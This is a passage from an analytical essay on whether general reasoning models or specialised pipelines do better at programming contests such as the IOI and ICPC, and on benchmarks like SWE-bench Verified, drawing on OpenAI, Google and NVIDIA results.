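With simple selection, o1-ioi submitted 50 random programs and o3 submitted the 50 that used the most reasoning. Changing the model from o1-ioi to o3 added about 240 points, roughly four times the 57 points that the strategy added to o1-ioi. The strategy would still have been worth having if it had also added 57 points to o3's score.

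The missing run matters less on Codeforces, where o1-ioi's strategy could have helped o3 only by choosing better among its programs. Even a perfect choice would have solved just six more of the 102 problems. But o3 already used a learned scoring function in that test, as o1-ioi's strategy did, so OpenAI had dropped only part of the pipeline.

It is harder to say why o3 was so much better. OpenAI credits further RL and says o3 had significantly more training compute than o1, but doesn't say how much more or what mix of tasks the model trained on.

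The word "general" is also ambiguous. RL is a general method, but developers can apply it to narrow material. OpenAI checked o3's progress on Codeforces problems during training, so contest programming was at least one of the skills it tracked. Google has been more open about its own general model. In *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Lin and Cheng (2025) write that Google's RL training had Gemini write code for some of the hardest problems programmers have faced. A general model in this sense has trained on many subjects, including contest programming, so its results are not evidence that training on other subjects alone would produce a strong contestant.

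In OpenAI's comparison, the more general model also had more compute, so its better results may only reflect the extra training. A cleaner experiment would give two copies of o1 the same amount of extra training, one on programming alone and the other on a broad mix of tasks. If the copy trained on the broad mix reached a higher Codeforces rating, that would be evidence that general training itself helps.

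### OpenAI's contests in 2025

The best evidence for OpenAI's view came after the paper. At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system entered the online track for AI, with the contestants' time limit and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 533.29, above the gold threshold of 438.3, and only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher. It got full marks on three of the six problems.

OpenAI used several general reasoning models and trained none of them for this contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the best of them had just reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that OpenAI used it unchanged for the IOI. Another model and a basic heuristic chose the submissions. Brown expected that by the following year the model might do better on its own than with any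 such procedure his team could design.

The next test came within weeks, at the ICPC World Finals. Teams of three students share one computer for five hours, and a program earns credit only if it passes every test. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said that GPT-5, then the company's main public model, and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit, with "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system's first submission was correct on 11 problems, and the hardest took nine submissions. Another OpenAI researcher later confirmed that the models could run their code but had no internet access.

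Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI moved from a long hand-written strategy for choosing submissions to a basic heuristic, and then to letting a model choose. Over the same period, its results rose from just below bronze to first place, as we would expect if the paper's argument is right. The ICPC result also answers one doubt about o3's IOI score, that it depended on a rule for picking submissions by the length of their reasoning, because OpenAI used no such rule at the ICPC.

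These were still not controlled experiments. OpenAI disclosed neither the computing power nor the number of programs behind each submission. In a Codeforces thread started by jonathanirvings, one commenter pointed to a line in the announcements exempting OpenAI from the more restrictive championship environment. Rohaninejad's statement that OpenAI trained no model specifically for the ICPC also does not rule out extensive training on similar problems.

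Google's entry solved 10 of the 12 problems, including one that no human team solved. Several copies of Gemini each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and revised their work based on all the attempts. People designed this procedure too, but like o3's selection rule, it doesn't depend on the rules of one contest.

### What a pipeline adds to the same model

Testing whether specialisation helps requires holding the model fixed. Samadi and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-120b on the IOI 2025 problems. Their clustering and tournament system, GenCluster, scored high enough for gold, about 147 points more than random selection from the same programs.

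GenCluster's results also suggest that o1-ioi was an early and fairly weak example of a specialised pipeline. o1-ioi's strategy added only 57 points over random selection, though it was tested on a different year's problems from GenCluster. But this weakness can't explain o3's lead, because o1-ioi would have scored lower than o3 even with perfect selection.

GenCluster uses a lot of computation. Its score rose from 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000. Generating those 5,000 programs per subtask used about 7.3 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the tournament used about as many again. OpenAI's general models scored 86.54 points more on the same problems with a much simpler way of choosing which programs to submit. In 2025, as in 2024, a pipeline raised one model's score a lot, but a stronger model scored higher without it.

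In September 2026 five of the eight NVIDIA researchers behind GenCluster separated the effects of training and test-time strategy in more detail. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, collected 22,000 contest problems, leaving out those they would use for testing. They started with Nemotron-3-Nano, a small model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, and specialised it in three stages:

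1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 1.2 million worked solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model.
2. In RL, it wrote 16 programs for each problem and received a reward only for those that earned full marks.
3. At test time, a procedure called GenCorrect wrote up to 200 programs per problem, submitted ten that differed from one another, and gave the model the resulting subtask scores and some earlier programs to improve on. Five such rounds used up the 50 submissions.

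To pick programs that differ, GenCorrect starts with one promising candidate and repeatedly adds the one least like those it already has. If C is the set chosen so far and sim(c, z) measures how similar two programs are, the next choice is the candidate c with the largest value of

min over z in C of (1 − sim(c, z))

It then forms a group around each chosen program and submits the most promising program from each group.

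The small model's scores on the IOI 2025 problems rose at every stage:

| Stage | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 130 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 280 |
| After RL | 1 | 291 |
| First round of GenCorrect | 10 | 360.6 |
| Five rounds of GenCorrect | 50 | 468.2 |

The final score is above the gold threshold of 438.3. Training more than doubled the model's score with a single program. More attempts could not have replaced this training, because the original model scored only 272 when all 200 of its programs counted, less than the trained model scored with one.

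The gain from GenCorrect is less clear, because the later rows also allow more submissions. The trained model scored 461 without feedback when Ficek and colleagues counted all 200 programs it had written, close to the 468 from GenCorrect. GenCorrect wrote up to 1,000 programs per problem but needed only 50 submissions. Much of its value therefore comes from the contest's limit on submissions, as with o1-ioi's strategy.

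RL added only 11 points, but this seems to be weak evidence against OpenAI's argument because the run was small. It used 2,847 training problems, and the team chose the version from step 39. The model also learned nothing from the reward on a problem when all 16 of its programs failed or all 16 passed. The fine-tuning copied the reasoning of a stronger model that someone else had already trained. Without fine-tuning, 30 steps of RL raised the original model only from 21.7% to 24.9% of the available points. The experiment shows that copying a strong model is much more efficient than a short RL run, but someone first has to train the strong model.

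### The general model that beat both specialised ones

Ficek and colleagues also fine-tuned a much larger model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, which uses 55 of its 550 billion parameters at a time. They compared both specialised models, Nano-CC and Ultra-CC, with general ones, counting a single program per problem:

| Model | IOI 2025, share of points | ICPC 2025, problems solved | LiveCodeBench Pro, problems solved |
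|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano-CC | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra-CC | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

GLM-5.2, a general model from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat both specialised models on all three tests. This is what we would expect if OpenAI's argument is right, and it comes from a team with no stake in proving it. However, the IOI 2025 problems were public before GLM-5.2 came out in 2026, so the model may have trained on them. The NVIDIA team kept them out of its own training data but had no control over Z.ai's.

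Specialised training also helped the stronger model less. On the IOI problems, fine-tuning added 24.8 percentage points to the small model's result and 5.2 to the large one's. The large model had less of this training, so the comparison isn't exact, but it makes sense that a stronger model has less to gain. Even so, specialisation let Nano-CC outperform the original Ultra on the IOI problems with about one-eighteenth as many active parameters, which is a good reason to specialise if a model has to run cheaply.

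GenCorrect had the opposite pattern. From the first round to the fifth, Nano-CC gained 107.6 points, while Ultra-CC, the stronger model, made better use of the feedback and gained 158.1, finishing at 502.0. If this holds for other models, a good test-time procedure may become more valuable as models improve, contrary to Brown's expectation. The team's main GenCorrect results cover only its own two models, so they don't show what GLM-5.2 would have scored with it.

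GenCorrect leaves more to the model than earlier pipelines did. Like OpenAI with o3, Ficek and colleagues gave the model the whole problem and let it choose which subtasks to attempt. GenCorrect needed up to 6,000 programs for the six problems, while GenCluster, which handled each of the 39 subtasks separately, generated 195,000.

### The 2026 olympiad

The strongest result for a specialised system came in August 2026, when Ficek and colleagues ran a version of Ultra-CC during the IOI in Tashkent. They ran it before the problems were public and under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above both the gold threshold of 361.12 and the 498.27 scored by the winner, Xu Qiwen of China. *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily, 2026) gives the same score for Xu. Ficek and colleagues believe theirs was the first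 AI system to outscore the best human on an IOI problem set. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings, and the system used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors.

The team had used the 2025 problems to choose three changes for this contest:

- **Training data.** They fine-tuned Ultra on solutions by GLM-5.2 instead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which raised its single-program score on the 2025 problems from 50.7% to 59.4%.
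- **The last round.** They wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200 and ran them on generated tests. The model then wrote a scoring script based on the problem's subtasks, and the system submitted the ten programs that the script ranked highest.
- **Speed.** They stored the model's numbers at lower precision, so that it wrote 3.7 times as fast. This lowered its single-program score by 6.6 percentage points but gave it time for many more attempts.

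These adaptations may not have mattered much. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the standard five-round procedure five times on the same problems. The runs averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score was 13.68 points above the average and within that range, so chance could explain the difference.

That comparison doesn't test specialisation as a whole, because the standard procedure also used a model fine-tuned on contest problems and feedback from the IOI's subtasks. The results include no score for a general model such as GLM-5.2 on the 2026 problems. They show that a specialised pipeline could still produce an outstanding result 18 months after OpenAI's paper, but that pipeline depended on a general model, because Ultra-CC learned from solutions that GLM-5.2 wrote.

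### From contests to other work

OpenAI's conclusion is about reasoning in general, and the model that reached gold level at both the IMO and the IOI is good evidence that one system can master more than one field. However, both contests consist of short, self-contained problems. To test more practical work, OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real issues in open-source Python projects. A model has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. o1 solved 48.9% of the tasks and o3 solved 71.7%, without any specialised test-time strategy.

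A gain of 22.8 percentage points suggests that o3's improvement went well beyond contests. But OpenAI didn't report a score for o1-ioi, which could have shown whether its extra training on contest problems also helped with ordinary software work. It's also unclear how much of o3's gain came from training on software tasks.

OpenAI has since abandoned SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). For example, some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions from memory.

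Faulty tests would have lowered the scores of both o1 and o3, so they probably don't explain the gap between the two models. Memorised solutions might explain some of it, but OpenAI did not check either model for memorisation. The company first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

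The paper's other practical test was HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 programming projects that involve several files and common web frameworks. GPT-4o completed about 51% of them at the first attempt, o1-preview about 61% and o1 about 64%. From o1-preview to o1, the Codeforces rating rose by 415 points, but the Astra result rose by only three percentage points. The scales differ, but this suggests that large gains in contests can come with small gains in project work. OpenAI did not test o3 on Astra, so the paper can't show whether its much larger Codeforces gain carried over to projects.
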